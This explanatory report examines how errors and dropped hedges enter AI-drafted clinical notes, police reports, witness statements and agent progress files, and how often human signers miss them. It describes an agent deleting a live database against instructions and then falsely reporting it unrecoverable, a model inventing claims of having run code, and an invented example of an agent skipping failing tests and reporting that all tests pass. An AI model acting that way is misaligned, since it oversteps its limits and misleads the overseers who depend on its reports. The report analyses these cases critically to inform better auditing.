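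Morgan's managers check that records are personal to the child, which is sensible, and that they don't look as though AI wrote them. Unless the file says elsewhere that AI drafted the record, the second check removes a clue that might have made a later reader more careful. Bruff's team recommends making it easier for decision makers to identify AI's part in these records.

People whose cases are recorded seem to care a good deal about whether a social worker checks what an AI writes, a check that some social workers finish in two minutes. Jed Meers of the University of York gave carers in England one of three versions of a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third also had an AI summary but didn't mention a check, and it scored far worse on almost every measure of fairness. The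 checked AI version did better than handwritten notes on some questions, such as whether the process was transparent, but worse on privacy and on being treated as a person.

### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that writes reports from body-camera recordings. In one draft, the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The officers corrected the draft.

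The details are less certain than most retellings suggest. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had told the city council a very similar story in late October. He had heard it from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police, and in his version the film was a Harry Potter one and a magic book also appeared and granted wishes. There may have been two incidents, or one story that changed as officers passed it on. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* attributes the error to Axon's Draft One, but the city was also testing a rival, Code Four, and FOX 13 didn't say which tool wrote the draft.

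Both versions of the story give the same cause, and it is plausible. A body camera's microphone picks up every voice in the room, including those on a television. Speech recognition turns them all into text, where film dialogue looks much like a witness's words, and the software may also assign the dialogue to the wrong speaker. The language model then has to write an account of what happened from a transcript in which somebody talks about becoming a frog. Unless something in the transcript marks the voice as coming from a film, the model is likely to include what it said.

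If the television had been showing a crime drama and a character had said, "There's a gun in the car," the draft might have stated that the man at the door told officers he had a gun in his car. That statement would sound plausible, and it might even seem to justify a search.

The officer who was there could still catch the error, but officers who use AI to draft reports get used to reading details they don't remember. Josh Weishar, a sergeant in Heber City, liked Draft One partly because its reports had more detail than Weishar would have written from memory. Most of those details are presumably right, and the more often the software correctly includes something an officer had forgotten, the less likely the officer is to suspect an unfamiliar detail is wrong.

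Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused AI-assisted police reports in a 2024 memo published by GeekWire. They described an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene, and warned that an officer with a deadline could easily miss such an error. If the officer then testified that the report was accurate, the defence could prove otherwise. Prosecutors might then have to disclose the false statement to defendants in the officer's later cases, a kind of consequence that doctors don't usually face when they overlook a scribe's mistake.

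Heber City police kept using AI to write reports, and by May 2026 they did so routinely. Sever told KPCW that a report that once took an hour could now take ten minutes (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). During the trial, the department hadn't switched on the Draft One setting that plants errors in reports, and Sever hadn't heard of it. The neighbouring Summit County sheriff's office did switch it on, but decided against buying the software because the time savings weren't impressive with careful checking.

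### Who said it, and did it happen?

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tried to measure AI errors on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. They ran four AI systems, including one of their own, on the picture and sound together. Each system had to transcribe the speech, identify each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and list events such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser.

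| System | Words transcribed wrongly | Utterances without the right speaker | Reported events that the recording didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The best system got about 94% of the words right but more than a quarter of the speakers wrong. In a police report, who spoke can matter more than the exact words. "I'll hit you" is a threat if the suspect said it and grounds for a complaint if the officer did. Most consultations involve two people in a quiet room, one of whom asks the questions, while a street arrest may involve six people shouting over each other. Every system did worse at detecting events on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise.

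These percentages probably overstate how often the systems invented something outright. An utterance counted as wrong if the system missed it or named the wrong speaker. Another language model judged whether the recording supported each event, and it had to count partly supported, doubtful and duplicated events as unsupported. However, it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of the 100 events they checked.

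Severe and disputed incidents are also overrepresented, because news outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings. British police have not used the system that Mustafa and Husain built, and none of the four systems is a commercial report writer with an officer editing its drafts. The results are best read as a warning about unedited drafts of reports on difficult incidents.

### Witness statements

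Police also write down what other people saw, and an invented detail in a witness's statement can damage that witness's credibility. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a British trial of ADA, a tool that drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness hadn't described the woman at all. Many statements include bland sentences like this, and a tired witness might well sign it.

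Even if the witness notices the error and the police remove it, in England and Wales the earlier version should still go on the list of unused material that the prosecution gives the defence. A defence lawyer could use that version to suggest that the witness had changed their story. In medicine, correcting a draft before filing it normally ends the matter.

Two officers who describe the same arrest often write similar statements already. If the same software polishes both, they may become nearly identical, and a defence lawyer could suggest that the officers colluded. Software that removes swearing might also delete the words that make something an offence.

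*Responsible AI in criminal justice* also recounts how an AI error entered police intelligence. In 2025 the authorities banned fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in England, partly on the basis of false intelligence about a match between the club and West Ham. West Midlands Police had believed that the error came from a Google search, but its chief constable later wrote that it came from Microsoft Copilot. By the time senior officers had to defend the false item, the force had lost track of where it came from.

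### When an agent's notes become its memory

A language model can take in only so much text at once, and unlike a doctor or police officer, an AI agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the last one. On a long job, the agent therefore writes itself a progress file or summary, which it reads at the start of the next session. If it writes that the customer database has moved to the new server, it will probably build on that in the next session without checking.

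The agent's next session is then in the same position as the nurse who opens a clinical note three years later, though the session may start within the hour. A manager who reads only the summary is in that position too. A day of further work can build on one error and be entirely consistent with it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. It then reported that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and restored it. If he had believed the report, it would have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because he would not have tried to recover the data.

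The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Readers found this memorable, but it is the hardest part of the account to check. A server's records can show that a command deleted the data and when, but they can't confirm the agent's motive, and a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found a similar pattern when it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* reports that the model often claimed to have run computer code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro. When questioned about such claims, it often defended them by inventing more details.

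The system discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply, so the model had no record to consult when a user later asked how it had reached an answer. Transluce suggests this as one possible reason that o3 wrote something that sounded right instead. An agent that summarizes a long session at the end could have the same problem if it can no longer see the early steps. It would do better to log each step as it happens.

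Both cases involve software from 2025, and neither shows how often such errors occur. They show that a fluent account of work can be false in ways its reader wouldn't guess, which is a good reason to check what newer agents write.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied stored memories more systematically. It tested memory systems, programs that pick facts out of long conversations and save them for later, using artificial conversations with about 15,000 facts to remember and 3,500 questions. The researchers checked each system's final answers, what it had saved, and whether it had updated a fact when the user's situation changed. They found that errors built up while the systems were saving and updating memories, and then carried through into the answers.

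An assistant that gives a wrong answer may be correctly reading a false memory. The mistake may date from a conversation weeks earlier, and correcting the answer in the chat won't help if the false memory stays in the store. HaluMem tested memories about users rather than notes about work, but an agent could make the same kinds of mistakes in a progress file, by writing an entry incorrectly or by failing to update one that is out of date.

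### The agent's entry and the system's entry

Software can also record events without asking a model to describe them. In an invented example, an agent has to fix three failing tests in a program that handles dates. The system's log might read:

> 14:02 Test run finished: 212 passed, 3 failed
>
> 14:05 File changed: date tests (3 tests set to "skip")
>
> 14:06 Test run finished: 212 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped

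The agent's own note of the same five minutes might be:

> Fixed the date problem. All tests pass.

The second sentence is almost true, since every test that ran passed, but the agent had switched off the three tests that mattered. The date problem is still there, but the next session would move on to something else. This error is similar to the one in the clinical note that recorded a planned ECG as done.

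The system's version has its own weaknesses. It omits the agent's reason for skipping the tests, and skipping them might have been reasonable if they were out of date. A day's work could fill thousands of lines like these, which is why people ask for a summary. It also covers only the events that somebody set the system up to record.

A log can also record a model's words accurately when what the model wrote is false. Hyperscribe, the clinical system that saves its exchanges with language models, would preserve the sentence "All tests pass" exactly as a model wrote it. The record would prove that the model wrote the sentence, but not that the tests passed.

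A better note would keep the agent's explanation and take the facts from the system's log: "Date problem not fixed. Skipped 3 failing tests at 14:05 because they seemed out of date; nobody has confirmed this." It is longer, but the agent in the next session would know where to start. Agents also have an advantage over scribes whose clinics delete the audio, because the system's log costs little to store and is usually less private than a consultation. The log has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, so that an auditor has an independent account to compare with the agent's own.

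## Whether the people who sign catch the errors

An auditor can check an agent's summary against the system's log, but most clinical notes get only one check before filing, from the doctor who signs them. That check protects the record only if doctors read the drafts and can spot the errors. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) argues that research on ambient scribes has shown neither, because it has mostly measured time and burnout. The best evidence comes from similar tasks, in which people checked draft messages, hospital summaries and police reports.

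### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), a study in the journal npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues observed how 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area handled AI drafts with known errors. The physicians read 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it.

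Four of the replies were seriously wrong. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when the message described a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

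In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Between seven and nine sent each flawed reply unchanged, so at least four edited it and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they found the drafts trustworthy and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

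These physicians were checking messages, and doctors might catch more or fewer errors in notes. They might catch more because a doctor who signs a note was at the visit, whereas these physicians had never met the patients. The physicians also knew that no real patient would suffer, which may have made them less careful. But they could compare each reply with the patient's whole message, while a doctor signing a note may have only a memory of the conversation. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be applied directly to clinical notes, but it is a reason to doubt that a doctor's check catches nearly everything.

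### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examines AI-written hospital courses, which are closer to a permanent record. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The researchers chose 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York from December 2023 and had an AI tool write a hospital course for each, to compare with the one physicians had written.

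Ten residents (doctors in training) then edited both versions to meet a quality standard. They had ten minutes to read a patient's chart and three minutes to improve each version, and nobody told them which one came from AI. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

Eight senior doctors compared the edited pairs, also without knowing who had written which. They judged the AI versions more complete and the overall quality about equal. But they found less false content in the physicians' version in 52 of their 200 ratings, and less in the AI version in only 19. Most of the 52 differences were slight.

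Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links this result to people's tendency to trust polished AI output. The residents didn't know a machine had written the text, so they can't have trusted it for that reason, but they may have trusted it because it read well. Or the AI drafts may have started with more errors and the residents removed only some of them. The ratings cover only the edited versions, so we can't tell what share of the errors the residents caught.

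The tool was also an early version. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write summaries of summaries, a workaround that often put events in the wrong order and that newer models don't need. Still, Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

### Ninety-two police supervisors

Police reports usually get a second check from a supervisor. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, and his colleagues tested this check with 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of about 22 years approving reports. According to the ACLU, these supervisors gave 354 ratings of 80 reports, including 20 that other officers had written with Axon's AI tool, Draft One. When the supervisors guessed which reports involved AI, they did no better than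 chance.

Supervisors don't need to recognise AI writing to do their job, so the findings on quality matter more. Adams and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall quality, but the supervisors rated the AI reports as less accurate and less complete. The estimated effect on accuracy would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The supervisors weren't approving everything they saw, but they approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, so their doubts about accuracy made no visible difference to the approval rate.

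The accuracy result is only suggestive. The supervisors hadn't been at the scene, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed. They also rated six separate qualities, and if AI made no difference to any of them, at least one would still show a gap this convincing about a fifth of the time. All six estimates were worse for the AI reports, which gives the result some support, although one person's ratings of the same report tend to rise and fall together.

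The ACLU concludes that experienced police managers can tell that AI reports are a step backwards. That seems too generous, because the managers approved the reports anyway.

### Why errors get past a careful reader

Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into "patient reports no fun". It also reports that cardiologists once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about having had cancer. A doctor who skims for anything odd would catch the first two mistakes but could easily miss the third, since it looks like normal medical advice. To catch it, the doctor has to remember not giving that advice.

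Good prose makes skimming more tempting. In Axon's *Draft One* quality study, experts rated the AI-assisted reports significantly better for terminology and coherence. A reader who takes those qualities as signs of care will trust a false sentence as much as a true one, because the software writes both equally well.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that people catch fewer omissions than false statements, even though a signer can find an omission only by remembering the event. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians in Biro's message test caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and of the false statements. That test made omissions easier to catch than usual, though, because the physicians could read the patient's message and use their medical knowledge to work out what the reply should have covered.

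In another study, clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions even with the source beside the summary. Nobody has published a figure for how often people notice that a fact is missing from its proper place when it appears elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy left off the allergy list. A signer who remembers reading about the allergy may not notice that it is missing from the list.

People also pay less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less watchful because most of the 18 drafts were fine. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, expects the same of officers. He says in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that people check a new tool closely at first and then "get comfy".

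Finally, reviewing a text takes less thought than writing one. A doctor who writes a note has to decide what mattered and why. Raka and colleagues cite research showing that people remember what they produce better than what they only read. Adams makes the same point about police work, where an officer may have to testify about a report a year later. A signer who remembers less of the event is less able to correct the record if someone disputes it.

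The problem may be worst for doctors in training. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres in which scribe users saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work, but residents saved 94 minutes. Residents therefore have the most reason to rely on a scribe, while they are still learning what a good note contains. Raka and colleagues also found no curriculum that explicitly covered ambient scribes at the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding.

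### What a thousand notes would leave on file

Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, close to the 5.3% that physicians reported in Taylor's study, and that the signer catches 60% of these errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 would have a serious error. The signer would correct 30 of them, and the other 20 would go on file. A hospital that files 1,000 notes a week would add about 1,000 notes with serious errors to its records each year.

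The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and the physicians in Biro's study caught only about a third of the errors. The table shows how many serious errors would remain per 1,000 notes at different catch rates.

| Drafts with a serious error | Signer catches 20% | Signer catches 33% | Signer catches 60% | Signer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 33 | 20 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 20 | 17 | 10 | 2.5 |
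| 1% | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Halving the error rate in drafts doesn't necessarily halve it in the records, because signers may check better drafts less carefully. If a better scribe halved the number of serious errors but signers then caught only 20% of them, the hospital would still file 20 errors. Signers' attention may not fall that far, and no study has followed them to find out.

The 20 errors left on file, out of the original 50, will also tend to be plausible, because signers remove the obvious ones first. Later readers will have little reason to question them.

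### The case for relying on signers

Defenders of review can point to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which found that in live pilots of AI-drafted messages, clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it, and many didn't use the drafts at all. Doctors may well be more careful with real patients than the physicians in Biro's study were with invented ones.

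Police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, also spent much of their time removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*. Adams's trial there found no time savings, perhaps partly because the officers took the review seriously.

In a Stanford pilot, eleven physicians received AI-written discharge summaries of their own patients, and AI text went into the final note in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates. In detailed feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. They rated 88 of the 100 as having no potential for harm even if nobody edited them.

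In one case described by Stanford (2026), the summary didn't mention that a patient had finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, or that the tablets the patient was still taking were preventive and for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that this omission posed no risk. The pilot shows that doctors can find plenty of errors when asked to list them, but it can't show how many they missed.

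Taylor's pilot measured the share of each note that physicians changed, but that share doesn't show whether they caught the errors. A doctor can rewrite one paragraph and leave a wrong dose in the next, and some of Biro's physicians did much the same.

Clinicians' own opinions are even weaker evidence. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as someone examined every note, but the study relied on the same clinicians to audit themselves. People can be wrong about how a tool affects their own work. About half the officers in Adams's trial said Draft One had saved them time, although the records showed that it hadn't.

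Signers also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British set and 7.1 in the American set. Missing facts were the most common kind, and doctors leave many facts out on purpose, so most of these notes were probably better than the averages suggest. Others had real errors, such as one that recorded a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

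Clinicians make errors too, but in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which compared summaries of 100 hospital stays, the AI summaries were more likely to contain them. The AI summaries also scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both scores are low, and reviewers liked the two kinds equally well.

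Hospitals need to know whether an AI draft that a doctor has checked is better than a note the doctor would have written alone. The NYU Langone study is the closest test of this, although its residents edited the physicians' versions too. The checked AI text was more complete but slightly less accurate. That may be a reasonable trade for a discharge summary, which the next doctor can compare with the rest of the chart, but it is a poor one for a police report that may be the main account of an arrest.

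### Would better tools help?

The most popular idea is to link each statement to its source. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic, which makes the hospital's record system, to add citations linking facts in the AI draft to the clinical notes they came from. A resident who doubts a date can then check it without searching the chart.

Researchers have tested such links, but mostly outside medicine and without counting the errors people caught. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a system that linked each claim in an AI answer to evidence in scientific papers. They trusted these answers less than answers with ordinary citations, but edited both about the same amount. Time pressure and a slow, complicated interface kept them from using the links much. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated how useful the source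 passages were. Without good passages, they often went back to searching for keywords.

Links also do little for omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags both suspicious sentences and source material that seems to be missing. Clinicians using these flags removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences in AI summaries and left 44% in place. This is one of the few tests of a review aid that measured corrections, but it involved only three clinicians, all co-authors. One used the flags less because they preferred to rewrite most summaries from scratch.

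Draft One's placeholders are meant to force the signer to fill gaps, which should help with omissions the software recognises. Nobody seems to have compared finished reports with and without this feature. Adams also knew of no evaluation of software that asks officers questions, though he thought it might be useful. Years ago, Quinn used a paper list of questions for officers taking reports of stolen cars, because by Quinn's estimate at least one in ten such reports is false. The questions included whether the owner could account for the keys and whether the owner was behind on payments. Officers who ask these questions at the scene get answers before the owner has had days to prepare them.

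Adams would rather keep officers writing. An officer would start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, let the AI turn it into clear prose, and then edit every sentence. This should preserve more of the officer's memory than reviewing a finished draft. There is a little support for this from medicine. *For the record*, a review of research on the technology, found that approval rates for notes were highest when clinicians wrote them together with AI. But people may approve of a note because they helped write it, so this doesn't show that the notes were more accurate.

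Planting errors in drafts could directly measure how well people catch them. Raka and colleagues propose giving trainees simulated notes with errors that become harder to find, then comparing how many errors the trainees caught with how many they thought they had caught. This training hasn't been tested yet. Biro's experiment shows that planted errors can work as a measure, but nobody seems to have published results from planting them in drafts that people are about to file.

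Draft One's absurd sentences about squirrels can show that an officer read the report, but not that the officer compared it with what happened. Planting a plausible error, such as the wrong knee or twice the dose, would test whether the signer checked the facts. It would also give a hospital its own figure to replace the assumed 60%, and might keep signers alert by making errors less rare. The software would have to track each planted error and remove any the signer missed, because failing to do so would leave a deliberate falsehood on file.

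## How hedges are lost when records are reused

Even a carefully checked note can mislead if somebody drops a hedge when reusing it. Suppose a doctor signs a note that says "possible pneumonia", a colleague shortens this to "pneumonia" in a summary, and the next hospital relies on the summary. The patient's record now contains a diagnosis that no doctor made. Hedges were being lost from records in this way long before AI, through copied notes, allergy lists and diagnosis codes.

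### Copying old notes into new ones

Doctors often write a new note by copying parts of an old one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured this in all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a US health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in the 2015 notes to 54.2% in the 2020 notes, though some of that rise may come from the method, since the 2015 notes had fewer earlier notes in the collection to match.

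Copying word for word keeps a hedge but loses its context. "Possible pneumonia" is useful on the day a doctor writes it, when colleagues know that an X-ray is due the next day. If the phrase is still in the notes a week later, a reader can't tell whether the doctors are still unsure or nobody has updated the text. Copying can also make one doctor's guess look like the opinion of several, since 45.9% of the duplicated text came from another author's note.

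Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copying can spread an error through a record until there are too many copies to correct. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, patients and clinicians agreed that cutting and pasting makes mistakes more likely, and two residents worried that it passes on bias and stigma.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute copying to the design of records software rather than to careless doctors. Most US records software is designed around a new note for every visit and every day of a hospital stay, and copying is the main way to keep important facts where colleagues will see them. A ban on copying would leave those facts scattered across many notes.

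By the researchers' figures, a doctor seeing ten patients with records of typical length would have more than 80 pages to read, which is a good reason to want AI summaries. But a summary rewords the text instead of copying it, so it may drop the hedges.

### Penicillin labels from childhood

Many allergy labels start with a remark like the one in the penicillin example. According to *De-Labelling Penicillin Allergies in the Paediatric Emergency Department*, 75% of penicillin allergy labels date from before the age of three, and patients keep them for life. *Penicillin Allergy, Really?* notes that even a vague reference to a childhood rash can lead to a label, which helps explain why so few people with a label turn out to be allergic.

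Lost hedges don't explain all of these labels, since some began as confident misdiagnoses and others as real allergies that later faded. *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy* (2019) estimates that 80% of patients with immediate penicillin allergy become tolerant after a decade. Nobody seems to have measured how many labels began as a "maybe". But a doctor who reads only "Allergy: penicillin" can't tell whether the patient had a mild rash as a toddler or a life-threatening reaction.

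The missing detail would help the next doctor decide what to do. *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy* classes an unknown reaction more than ten years ago as low risk if nothing about it suggests an immediate allergy. A patient with that history can take a dose of amoxicillin under medical supervision, which usually shows whether they are allergic. The caller in the example might well qualify, but a doctor would know this only if the record included her uncertainty.

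Once a penicillin allergy label is on file, it is hard to remove. According to *Patients’ acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care*, general practice records can be incomplete, patients often don't remember the reaction, and most eligible patients in the UK don't get tested because there isn't enough capacity. Patients with incorrect labels tend to have longer hospital stays and more infections with resistant bacteria such as MRSA.

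### A coding rule that drops "probable"

US hospitals translate diagnoses into codes from a classification called ICD-10-CM, and the official rules for inpatients deliberately remove hedges. If the diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "suspected", "possible" or "still to be ruled out", the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) requires coders to code the condition "as if it existed or was established". For outpatients, coders must not code a "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis, and instead record whatever is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result.

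If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" for a patient with a fever and a cough, the coded record lists pneumonia after a hospital stay but a fever and a cough after a clinic visit. If a hospital doctor can't decide between two diagnoses and writes "either/or", the coder records both as confirmed. HIV is an exception, because coders may record only confirmed cases.

CDC's reason for the inpatient rule is that the tests and early treatment for a probable diagnosis closely resemble those for an established one. That makes sense if the code is meant to show what the hospital did and should be paid for, but the rule works badly when someone later treats the code as medical history. Some scribes draw on existing records, and one that found the pneumonia code might write "history of pneumonia" in a new note. Telling the scribe to preserve hedges wouldn't help, because the code doesn't contain one.

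### How models change the certainty of a sentence

When a hedge is still in the text, a model can remove it by rewording. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *certainty distortion* for a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that was supposed to preserve its meaning. The rewrite may sound more certain than the original (inflation) or less certain (deflation). The rate of distortion is the share of rewrites that show either change.

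Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a set that a classifier had labelled uncertain. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and put the X-ray findings into simpler language for patients.

Scoring each sentence's certainty separately proved unreliable, so the researchers had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two versions. The judge saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the original, and picked one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed. If it chose a different version each time, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

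To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, each judging 20. The judge's answers correlated with the average human view at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one randomly chosen person, though people often disagreed with one another. They appear to have seen only scientific findings, so this check gives weaker support to the X-ray results.

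The table shows the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
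| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models made sentences more certain more often than they made them less certain. On the X-ray sentences, four of the five did so at least 1.5 times as often, while Llama more often made sentences less certain. The number of sentences that could move in each direction doesn't fully explain the imbalance, because models strengthened the least certain X-ray sentences in 25% to 30% of cases but weakened the most certain ones in fewer than 16%.

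These rates include slight shifts in certainty, like the one that changing "suggests" to "indicates" might produce. If only clear shifts count, the rate for news rewriting falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%. An older classifier also gave lower rates. It found changes in only 6% to 13% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences, but nearly all of those changes inflated certainty, even for Llama. The evidence that models tend to inflate certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence of how often they do it.

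Models may drop hedges partly to save words. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But several models also inflated about half of the news sentences that they rewrote to within one word of the original length. The researchers found no meaningful link between the distortion and how far the models said they agreed with each scientific claim, which suggests that the models weren't removing doubts because they had other reasons to accept the claims.

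Human writers do this too. The judge found a change in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings, about half the lowest rate for a model. The comparison isn't fair, because the journalists may have known more than the one sentence and had different aims.

In tests on the scientific findings, setting a model to always pick the most likely next word instead of choosing partly at random made distortion 9% to 20% more common, though a developer might expect this setting to keep the model closer to the source. Most of the extra changes were inflation.

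### Five paraphrases in a row

A medical record may be rewritten several times, from a consultation note to a referral letter, a discharge summary and a summary of that summary. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, then compared each version with the original.

Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but the share of X-ray sentences that were inflated kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the inflated share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth versions, while the deflated share stayed roughly level. Half of the sentences came from a set labelled certain and had less room to become firmer, so Haiku probably inflated more than 40% of the hedged ones.

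In one example, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". A reviewer comparing the first two versions would probably accept such a small change, but one comparing the last version with the original would see that a possible finding was now recorded as definite.

The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words per hundred words as the scientific ones, which may be why they kept changing for longer. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also didn't have people pass the same sentences along a chain, so we don't know whether human paraphrasers would do better.

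### Larger models and stricter instructions

The five models were mostly small and cheap, so the researchers also tried larger ones from the same companies. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% with Opus 4.7. Size made much less difference with the X-ray paraphrases, where the three Claude models changed 29.1%, 27.0% and 27.4%. Among OpenAI's models, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini did best, at 11.1% against 19.0% for the full GPT-5.4. The full GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and its ratings might have been biased towards its own writing, but the older classifier ranked OpenAI's models in the same order.

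These tests ran between March and May 2026, so they don't cover models released later. They suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume a bigger model will keep the hedges in a record.

The researchers next added instructions to the prompt, this time only for the scientific findings. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and finally one to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

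The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors. Rewrites became about equally likely to overstate and understate the original's certainty, but roughly four in ten still did one or the other. That balance is some help to a researcher who averages over thousands of sentences, but not to a patient whose suspected allergy has become definite, even if the model has made another patient's definite allergy sound doubtful.

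### Why whole X-ray reports seem safer

When the models rewrote whole X-ray findings sections instead of single sentences, the distortion rate was only 2% to 5%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the single-sentence rate because it is an average over all the sentences in the reports, most of which are plain statements such as "The right lung is clear." The researchers chose reports with at least one uncertain sentence, but they counted the other sentences too.

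The low figure for whole reports is compatible with the much higher one for single sentences. Suppose a report has six sentences, about the average in the collection, and only one contains a hedge. If a model inflates that sentence 27% of the time and leaves the others alone, the rate over all sentences is 27% divided by six, or 4.5%, even though more than a quarter of such reports would have lost their only hedge.

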